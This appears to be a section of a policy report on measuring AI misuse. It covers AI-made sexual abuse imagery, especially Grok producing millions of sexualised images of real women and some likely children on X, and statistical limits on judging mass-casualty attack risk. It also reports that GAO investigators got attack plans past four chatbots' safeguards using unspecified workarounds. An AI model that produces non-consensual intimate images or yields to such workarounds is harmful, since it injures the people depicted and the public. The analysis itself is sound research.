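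Surveys suggest that the foundation sees very little of this material. *Harm without limits* cites a study by UNICEF, ECPAT and Interpol in which at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes within the past year. The foundation's 8,029 items mostly reflect what circulates where analysts can look. The count leaves out material that stays on a private computer or is sent in encrypted messages, and open-weight models are well suited to producing such material unseen.

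### Why these offenders avoid closed services

*Harm without limits* says that open-source models "remain the tool of choice" for offenders who make these images, because no company moderates or detects what the models produce. In December 2025, analysts found 202 altered models that offenders had shared with each other on one dark-web forum.

Some forums tell members not to use cloud services such as xAI's chatbot Grok, and ban those who try. Members worry that the company could keep their requests and that the police could trace them, and they say less about refusals. Monitoring therefore seems to be the safeguard that matters most for this group, and it works by deterring them from sending requests.

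But monitoring mainly displaces the offence, because the forum members who avoid Grok continue with open-weight models. It may also have deterred other people from offending at all, but they would have no reason to appear on these forums.

The foundation's account is strongest for experienced offenders on the dark web, who value anonymity and are willing to learn how to run a model. People without those skills can use websites that produce abusive videos and have no safeguards. A visitor usually can't tell which model such a website runs on. Claims about which model made an image can also be impossible to check. In January 2026 an offender posted 16 images on a dark-web forum and said they came from Grok. Analysts judged three of them illegal under UK law but could not verify where they came from.

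### A count by model on 4chan

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) come closer to a count by model in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, which covers sexual images of real people in general. They collected posts from one board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days from 27 January 2026 and identified 24,105 AI-made items, about a third of them videos. They used commercial software to estimate which generator had made each item. One family of open-weight models accounted for about 43% of the images, and a single open-weight model for 66.5% of the videos.

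The remaining items could have come from other open-weight models, of which there are many, rather than closed ones. The software also ranks possible sources by confidence, so these shares are estimates. 4chan has few rules, which attracts people whose pictures other sites would remove. The study is good evidence that images on this board come from open-weight models, but it can't show what share come from them elsewhere.

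It does help explain why download counts are a poor measure of harm. Many people on the board don't make anything. They post a photograph and ask someone else to alter it, and a small group of producers meets most of the demand. The most prolific producer made 780 items, about 3% of the total. Someone who can't run an open-weight model can therefore still get what it produces, and one download can lead to harm to hundreds of people. More than half of the items (55.8%) showed people who were not celebrities.

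### Grok's image editing on X

Closed generators can cause harm on a much larger scale when their safeguards are weak. Users of X, the social network owned by xAI, can mention Grok's public account in a reply, and its answer appears in the same thread. On 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature for altering photographs, and many used it to undress or sexualise pictures of women and children, as The Independent reported.

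*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that requests to Grok rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, and 101 of those as likely to show children. At these rates, Grok would have posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 likely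 to show children.

Given the size of the random sample, the true share should be within about one percentage point of 65%, if the classification was correct. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 cases, which are consistent with a total of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of a sexualised image matters far more. The group counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This would include Musk's picture of himself and images people made by altering their own photographs, so the number of abusive images is lower than the 3 million sexualised images counted.

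The New York Times made its own estimate using 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. Its journalists used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million over nine days, were sexualised images of women. This is lower than the campaign group's 3 million mainly because it leaves out men and children. The Independent reports that the group's total includes almost 2 million images of women, so the two estimates nearly agree on women.

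Other shares vary with what researchers counted. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, in 53% of them. TechSpot (2026) reported a researcher's figure of 85% for sexualised images.

### After the restrictions

On 9 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate Grok app stayed free. On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop the account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

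The most useful count from after the restrictions is in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update from AI Forensics, the non-profit that published Bouchaud's study. It reports that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to less than 10% by 13 and 14 January. The comparison follows one model over less than three weeks, so it is close to the before-and-after design that best isolates the effect of safeguards.

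The share had already fallen when X announced its technical measures on 14 January, which complicates the result. X may have started blocking requests before the announcement, as AI Forensics suspects. The payment rule had also changed who could request images. People who pay for X may want different pictures from those who took part for free, and they may be more careful once the company has their payment details. Public outrage or users getting bored could also explain some of the fall.

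Grok's own app and website offer a rough check on whether X's restrictions caused the fall there, because the restrictions did not apply to them. AI Forensics found that they still produced far more explicit images than the account on X did, including full nudity and sexual acts. Euronews (2026) reports that in AI Forensics' mid-January analysis of what Grok's users had generated, an overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Demand for such images had therefore not disappeared, which makes it more likely that the restrictions caused at least part of the fall on X. The check is weak because the app has different users and there is no matching figure for December. Some people may also have moved from X to the app, in which case part of the fall was only a shift between one company's products.

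A later study shows that the restrictions did not end the abuse on X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. An open-weight model flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse, and one researcher checked each one. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05% of the 50,041, a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and received one. The share falls to 2.94% if we exclude 57 conversations in which users presented themselves as the person pictured.

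The images from another 1,436 conversations were no longer available, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. Even if all had been abusive, the share would be about 5.8%.

Part of the difference between this 3% and the earlier 65% comes from the studies' definitions, so the two figures don't show that the restrictions cut abuse by more than 95%. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted everyone in revealing clothing, no matter who had asked for the picture, whereas Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request for an intimate image of a real person. Fontana and colleagues also have no data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell.

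| Source | Period | What it counted | Share of Grok's images on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | People in minimal clothing | Less than 10% |
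| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Intimate images of real people, made on request | About 3% (of conversations with an image) |

The figures from Bouchaud and AI Forensics are the best basis for a comparison because only they use the same measure. They imply that the share fell to a fifth or less of its earlier level.

Shares also don't show the drop in volume. Conger and colleagues report that the payment rule significantly reduced the number of images, but they don't give the new number. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December asked for an image. In the sample that Fontana and colleagues collected, only 2.5% of conversations contained an image that Grok had made. The first figure measures requests and the second measures finished images, but a gap this wide suggests that people were making far fewer images.

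Fontana and colleagues traced the 1,526 remaining cases to 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. X could have banned those nine accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do. Reuters also tested Grok after the restrictions and found that it still produced sexualised images of people without their consent, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026).

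### Weak safeguards or an easy button

The surge on X may have been due as much to convenience as to weak safeguards. Fontana and colleagues note that making a fake sexual picture and publishing it used to be separate tasks that each took time and skill. With Grok, a single public reply did both. The photographs were also already on X. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies mentioning Grok came from someone other than the author of the original post. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the New York Times that earlier tools "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" that Grok had.

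Open-weight generators with no refusals were free to download long before Grok's new feature, so if refusals had been the only barrier, the people who used Grok could have made the same pictures earlier. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Grok's account posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a video takes more work than a still image and many of the pictures on X were milder. But the difference is large enough to suggest that most of Grok's users would never have installed a generator of their own.

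Weak safeguards were still necessary. If Grok had refused nearly all of these requests, the new feature would have produced few sexualised images however many people tried it. Convenience mainly increases the number of requests, and safeguards reduce the share that succeed, so in the formula for successful misuse the two multiply. An invented example shows the consequence:

| | 20,000 requests a day, from people who seek out a tool | 300,000 requests a day, with a button on a social network |
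|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards (90% answered) | 18,000 images | 270,000 images |
| Strong safeguards (10% answered) | 2,000 images | 30,000 images |

The button adds 252,000 images a day when safeguards are weak and 28,000 when they are strong. Strong safeguards prevent 240,000 images a day with the button and 16,000 without it. No one can split the 270,000 images into a percentage due to the button and a percentage due to weak safeguards, because each increases the other's effect.

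The real figures partly separate the effect of safeguards from the effects of convenience and publicity. The fourteenfold jump in images at the end of December probably reflects the new feature and Musk's publicity. No source reports that xAI loosened Grok's refusals that week, although *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Grok's account admitted to "lapses in safeguards" in a post. The later fall in the share of revealing images is better evidence about safeguards, but the payment rule partly worked by making the tool less convenient, since it charged for something that had been free.

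Inconvenience deters some people much more than others. Having to install software may be enough to stop someone who would alter a stranger's photograph on impulse. Members of dark-web forums have already installed it, and they avoid Grok because they fear the police. Safeguards on a popular closed generator therefore probably prevent a great deal of casual abuse without pushing much of it to other tools, but they do much less to stop committed offenders.

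The casual and committed groups also cause different kinds of harm. Many of the pictures on X showed adults in swimwear or underwear, which can still humiliate the person shown. Of the AI-made child abuse videos that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed in 2025, 65% fell into the most severe category in UK law. Counting every image equally makes a weakly guarded closed generator look far worse than open-weight ones, but counting only the most severe material might reverse the order.

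### Whether abuse moves elsewhere

The best evidence on displacement concerns the closure of a website rather than a generator. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. A week later MrDeepfakes shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened on three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025.

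Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimated how much fake sexual material people would have posted on those sites without the shutdown and the law. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site, chosen because together they had tracked the section for fakes before the two events. If the section for fakes then rises above the mix, something has affected fakes in particular. On all three sites, posts or requests rose above the expected level and stayed there. They conclude that the shutdown and the law mostly moved the activity instead of reducing it.

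That conclusion may be too strong. Open-weight video generators also spread during 2025, and they would have increased AI-made fakes without affecting ordinary pornography, so the synthetic control can't remove their effect. On one site the rise began before the House vote, so better tools could explain it at least as well as people leaving MrDeepfakes. The rise on other sites also doesn't show that the total stayed the same, because the study would have to subtract what people no longer posted on MrDeepfakes. But the rise does make it unlikely that closing one large site greatly reduced activity on the others.

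MrDeepfakes users had also sought out a specialised forum, so they were probably more committed than most people who asked Grok for a picture. If convenience matters as much as the surge on X suggests, a smaller share of Grok's users would have moved to open-weight generators after January 2026. The same method could test this by comparing activity on specialised forums before and after X's restrictions. Cui and colleagues' 4chan data begin on 27 January, almost two weeks after the second restriction, so they cannot show whether Grok's users had moved there.

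## Mass-casualty attacks: what an absence of cases can show

Researchers can count millions of abusive images, but the original warnings about AI misuse were about attacks that kill or injure large numbers of people. Such attacks are rare with or without AI. As of October 2026, nobody had credibly linked one to help from an open or closed model, so researchers have no cases to count.

### The record so far

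Whether there has been a case depends on how large an attack must be to count. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and others at Harvard published in October 2026, discusses the first major attack as still to come. Casper told the university's newspaper that an attack would count as major if it killed or seriously injured over 50 people or caused over a billion dollars in damage (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). The group chose these thresholds because some laws on advanced AI use similar ones.

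Many cases fall below that line. Those in the tracker behind *Guardrails Under Test* average a little over two deaths each. Police called the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing of January 2025 the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device, according to *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense. The Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* says only that the bomber reportedly used it in planning. A Canadian school shooter allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026. In late August, police in Montreal arrested a teenager who they say may have planned a school attack with AI. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* opens with that case.

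An attacker who consulted a chatbot did not necessarily need it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the American think tank CSIS, says Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi learned about explosives from both ChatGPT and YouTube. If ChatGPT had refused to help, he might still have learned enough from YouTube. As chatbots become as common as search engines, more attackers will have used one, whether or not it made a difference.

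The count of zero for large AI-enabled attacks is also less certain than it looks. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who told her they had begun using AI years ago. Breaking Defense cites a study that found the group using it to plan attacks and design explosive devices. Boko Haram is one of the deadliest armed groups in the world and kills people by conventional means, so if a chatbot had helped it plan an attack that killed 60 people, investigators might never have found out. The record therefore shows only that nobody has recognised an AI-enabled attack above the threshold.

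### How little a zero rules out

Even a reliable zero leaves a wide range of possible rates. If attacks happen independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none in T years is

chance of no attack = e^(−rate × T)

The chance of seeing no attacks in T years falls to 5% when the yearly rate multiplied by T is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is therefore about 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. Two years without an attack are compatible with a true rate as high as 1.5 a year. The true rate could be far lower, because the bound only marks the point above which an absence of attacks would start to be surprising.

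| Time without an attack | 95% upper bound on attacks per year | Chance of seeing none if the true rate is one every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 95% |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 82% |
| 4 years | 0.75 | 67% |
| 10 years | 0.3 | 37% |
| 30 years | 0.1 | 5% |

The bound depends on the period counted. Counting from ChatGPT's release four years ago would give a bound of 0.75 attacks a year, but that includes years when models were too weak to help, which are not evidence about the danger of models that can. OpenAI reported that one of its closed models was close to giving novices such help in December 2025. If open-weight models reached that point four months later, the average lag that Epoch AI found, people have had them for about eight months. The bound is then 4.5 attacks a year, which is more than almost anyone has predicted.

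This method cannot measure the risk of rare disasters. Greenblatt estimated the added chance of a lethal pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% a year would take 3,000 years without such a pandemic.

A change in the rate is just as hard to see. Breaking Defense mentions the Tokyo sarin attack of 1995 and the American anthrax letters of 2001 among a handful of chemical and biological attacks in recent decades. Counting only those two gives a rate of about one attack every 15 years, which implies an 88% chance of none in any two-year period. If AI had tripled the rate, the chance would still be 68%, so two years without an attack would be more likely than not in either case.

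The calculation also assumes that somebody has decided what to look for. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of the catastrophic risks of advanced AI are unanticipated as well as unobserved. A count of biological attacks gives no bound on a kind of harm that nobody has anticipated.

### Two zeros and no ratio

The comparison between open and closed models needs the ratio of their misuse rates, and zero divided by zero has no value. Collecting the zeros for longer doesn't help much. If both kinds of model have been available for the same T years, the chance that neither produces an attack is

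chance of two zeros = e^(−(open rate + closed rate) × T)

The formula depends only on the sum of the two rates. Suppose the sum is 0.1 attacks a year. The open and closed rates might be equal, at 0.05 each, or the rate for unguarded open models might be 99 times as high, at 0.099 against 0.001. In both cases, the chance of seeing no attacks of either kind over two years is 82%. An absence of attacks can therefore show that the combined rate is not very high, but it is no evidence for one ratio over another.

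Comparing open-weight and closed models is much harder for mass-casualty attacks than for images or hacking. Unequal detection and differences between users bias the counts of image and hacking cases, but researchers can at least try to correct for them. For mass-casualty attacks, both counts are zero, so no correction can produce a ratio.

### The argument from absence

Uncensored models are free and answer most harmful requests. If refusals and monitoring had been the main thing preventing ill-intentioned people from committing mass murder, removing them should have led to attacks. It hasn't, so something else must be holding attacks down. In the formula for successful misuse, an uncensored model's compliance rate is close to one and the product is still close to zero, so one of the other factors must be very small.

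The absence of cases involving closed models fits this argument too, because their safeguards can be bypassed. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) used common workarounds to get feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

The strength of the argument depends on how many attacks we should expect to have seen by now if the safeguards explanation is right. If the expected number is three, the chance of seeing none is 5%, and the absence of attacks is strong evidence against the explanation. If the expected number is 0.1, the chance is 90%, and the absence is very weak evidence. Much of the disagreement is about this number, though people on both sides seldom state it. There are three main reasons to think it is small.

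One reply is that open-weight models reached the relevant ability late, or have not reached it yet. In the trial with 153 novices, even a leading model from mid-2025 gave no significant advantage in the laboratory. Uncensored models from before then were probably no more useful to a would-be bioterrorist, so the absence of attacks using them is little evidence about safeguards. This is a good reply, but it also applies to closed models. If an open-weight model was too weak to help, so was a closed model of the same ability, and its safeguards had no catastrophe to prevent. Safeguards can then have mattered only on closed models that were ahead of the best open ones. The reply also goes out of date quickly. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) already put open-weight models only a few months behind closed ones.

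It works less well for conventional attacks, which need no rare scientific knowledge. Breaking Defense compares the Boston Marathon bombing with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. A fairly ordinary model could help with some of these. CSIS is more sceptical that a model would help, because much of the information is already online and untrained attackers often fail through stress, inexperience or poor organisation.

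Another reason is that few people attempt such attacks. CSIS describes terrorist groups as conservative, because a failed experiment can expose a network or waste scarce money. It notes that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Historically, most groups have shown little interest in biological weapons meant to kill on a large scale.

A shortage of attackers may well be the main reason for the absence, but safeguards could still prevent a large share of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Suppose that ten people or groups a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and that an unguarded model raises each one's chance of success from 0.5% to 1.5%. The expected number of successes rises from 0.05 a year to 0.15. Two years without a success would be likely in both cases (90% at the lower chance and 74% at the higher), yet safeguards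 that kept the chance at 0.5% would prevent two thirds of the successful attacks expected with the unguarded model.

The number of attempts may also change. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the attempt rate, the success rate and severity. They judge that AI-assisted planning will probably increase both rates, while physical barriers limit severity. They state that these judgements cover only the direction of change, not its size, so they don't provide the missing number.

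The last reason is that uptake takes time. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke describe four phases in which violent groups adopt a technology: flawed experiments, refinement, a breakthrough with a sharp rise in effective use, and a contest with the authorities. They place the Islamic State near the beginning of this process with AI. Its supporters started making propaganda images with AI around 2023. In June 2025 the magazine of its Afghan branch told readers that using AI was a personal religious duty, then retracted this. The magazine's advice was mostly about cloud-based chatbots and showed a shallow understanding of the technology. People at that stage are unlikely to be running an uncensored model on their own server.

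Early use of a technology can be a poor guide to later use. Kempkey and colleagues report 5 drone attacks by Mexican cartels in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. An analyst who concluded from the 2020 figure that cartels had little use for drones would have been wrong within a year. But people who attribute an absence of cases to slow uptake can do so indefinitely unless they say in advance how long they expect the slow period to last. Juelich's interviews also suggest that some groups adopt technology faster than the Islamic State's magazine implies.

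These replies reinforce each other, because the quantities they concern multiply:

expected attacks = years available × attempts per year × added chance of success × share of attackers who use such a model

Suppose that, in the eight months since open-weight models may have become useful, there were ten attempts a year, a quarter of attackers used an uncensored model, and the model raised their chance of success by one percentage point. The expected number of extra successful attacks is then about 0.02, and seeing none is 98% likely. With 100 attempts a year, half of attackers using such a model and ten added percentage points, the expected number is 3.3, and seeing none is only about 4% likely. All of these inputs are guesses, but the absence of cases so far is evidence against the second view, that many capable people were waiting for an unguarded model. It is almost no evidence against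 the more moderate view, which is closer to most published warnings. The lag-matched test has the same weakness, since it also needs an expected number of cases large enough for their absence to be surprising.

### A prediction about the first attack

The Belfer Center paper studies how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur. One prediction, as Casper described it to Pazzanese, is that a very large AI-enabled attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

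If a mass-casualty attack came through an uncensored open-weight model, and the model had really helped, we could no longer say that models are too weak to help with that kind of attack. The case would also fit the view that safeguards had been preventing attacks elsewhere. If the attack came through a poorly guarded closed model, we would learn more about the quality of safeguards than about openness.

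An attack with help from a well-guarded closed model would count against the prediction. But such a case would be hard to recognise under the wording Casper used in the interview, because almost everyone would describe safeguards as poor after they had failed to prevent a major attack. The GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of four of the most widely used services, so all four could arguably be called poorly guarded already. The prediction can be properly tested only if someone rates the closed models before the attack, as FAR.AI's leaderboard does, and keeps to that rating afterwards.

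The prediction would also be a better test of safeguards if it included how often each kind of model should be involved. Open-weight models and weakly guarded closed models together make up a large part of the market, so an attacker who picked a model almost at random would have a good chance of making the prediction come true.

### What one attack would show

Suppose that next year investigators trace a mass-casualty attack to an uncensored model. With Bayes' rule, we can calculate how far this should change someone's mind. They would take the probability they gave each explanation before the attack, multiply it by how likely such an attack would be if that explanation were true, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

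This example uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, treats the four explanations for the absence of catastrophes as mutually exclusive, each starting at 25%. If safeguards have been the main obstacle, an attack next year might have a 20% chance, and it would almost certainly involve a model without them. If models have been too weak, they may become capable enough during the year, so the chance of an attack might also be 20%. But safeguards would not then determine whether an attack happens, and the attacker might be as likely to use a guarded model as an uncensored one. The same goes for the other two explanations.

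| Main explanation | Belief before | Chance of an AI-enabled attack in the year | Chance that it happens and involves an uncensored model | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards prevent misuse | 25% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Models are too weak | 25% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| The main obstacles lie outside AI | 25% | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| It is too early to tell | 25% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

After a single attack, belief in the safeguards explanation doubles from 25% to 50%, which is still only even odds. Belief that the main obstacles lie outside AI falls the most, from 25% to 5%. The attack would therefore be better evidence that AI can help with mass murder than that safeguards had been preventing it.

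A year with no such case would change much less, lowering belief in the safeguards explanation from 25% to 22%. If the chances stayed the same every year, seven years without a case would bring it down to 10%.

Even the move to 50% is probably too large, because the example assumes that the model mattered. Some attackers would have succeeded without the uncensored model on their computer. If such attackers add five percentage points to the chance of a case like this under every explanation, belief in the safeguards explanation rises only to 42%. The attacker may also have preferred a local model for privacy, even though a closed one would have answered the same questions. If 80% of attackers would choose an uncensored model for such reasons, whatever the main obstacle is, the figure is 38%.

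One case would also be weak evidence of how dangerous open models are relative to closed ones. If the two kinds had been available equally long and investigators were equally likely to trace either, one attack with an open model and none with a closed one would rule out, at the 95% level, only that open models are less than one-nineteenth as dangerous as closed ones. To reject the idea that both are equally dangerous, researchers would need five attacks in a row with open models, which would have about a 3% chance of happening if the idea were true.

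Investigators would learn more from the attacker's prompts than from the name of the model. They might well recover the prompts, because a mass-casualty attack would lead to a far more thorough search of the attacker's devices than most cybercrime does. They could then test the same prompts, in secure conditions, on closed models that have safeguards and similar ability. Suppose those models would have a 90% chance of refusing if the safeguards explanation is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. A refusal would raise belief in the explanation from 50% to 64%, while an answer would lower it to 17%, which is less than before the attack.
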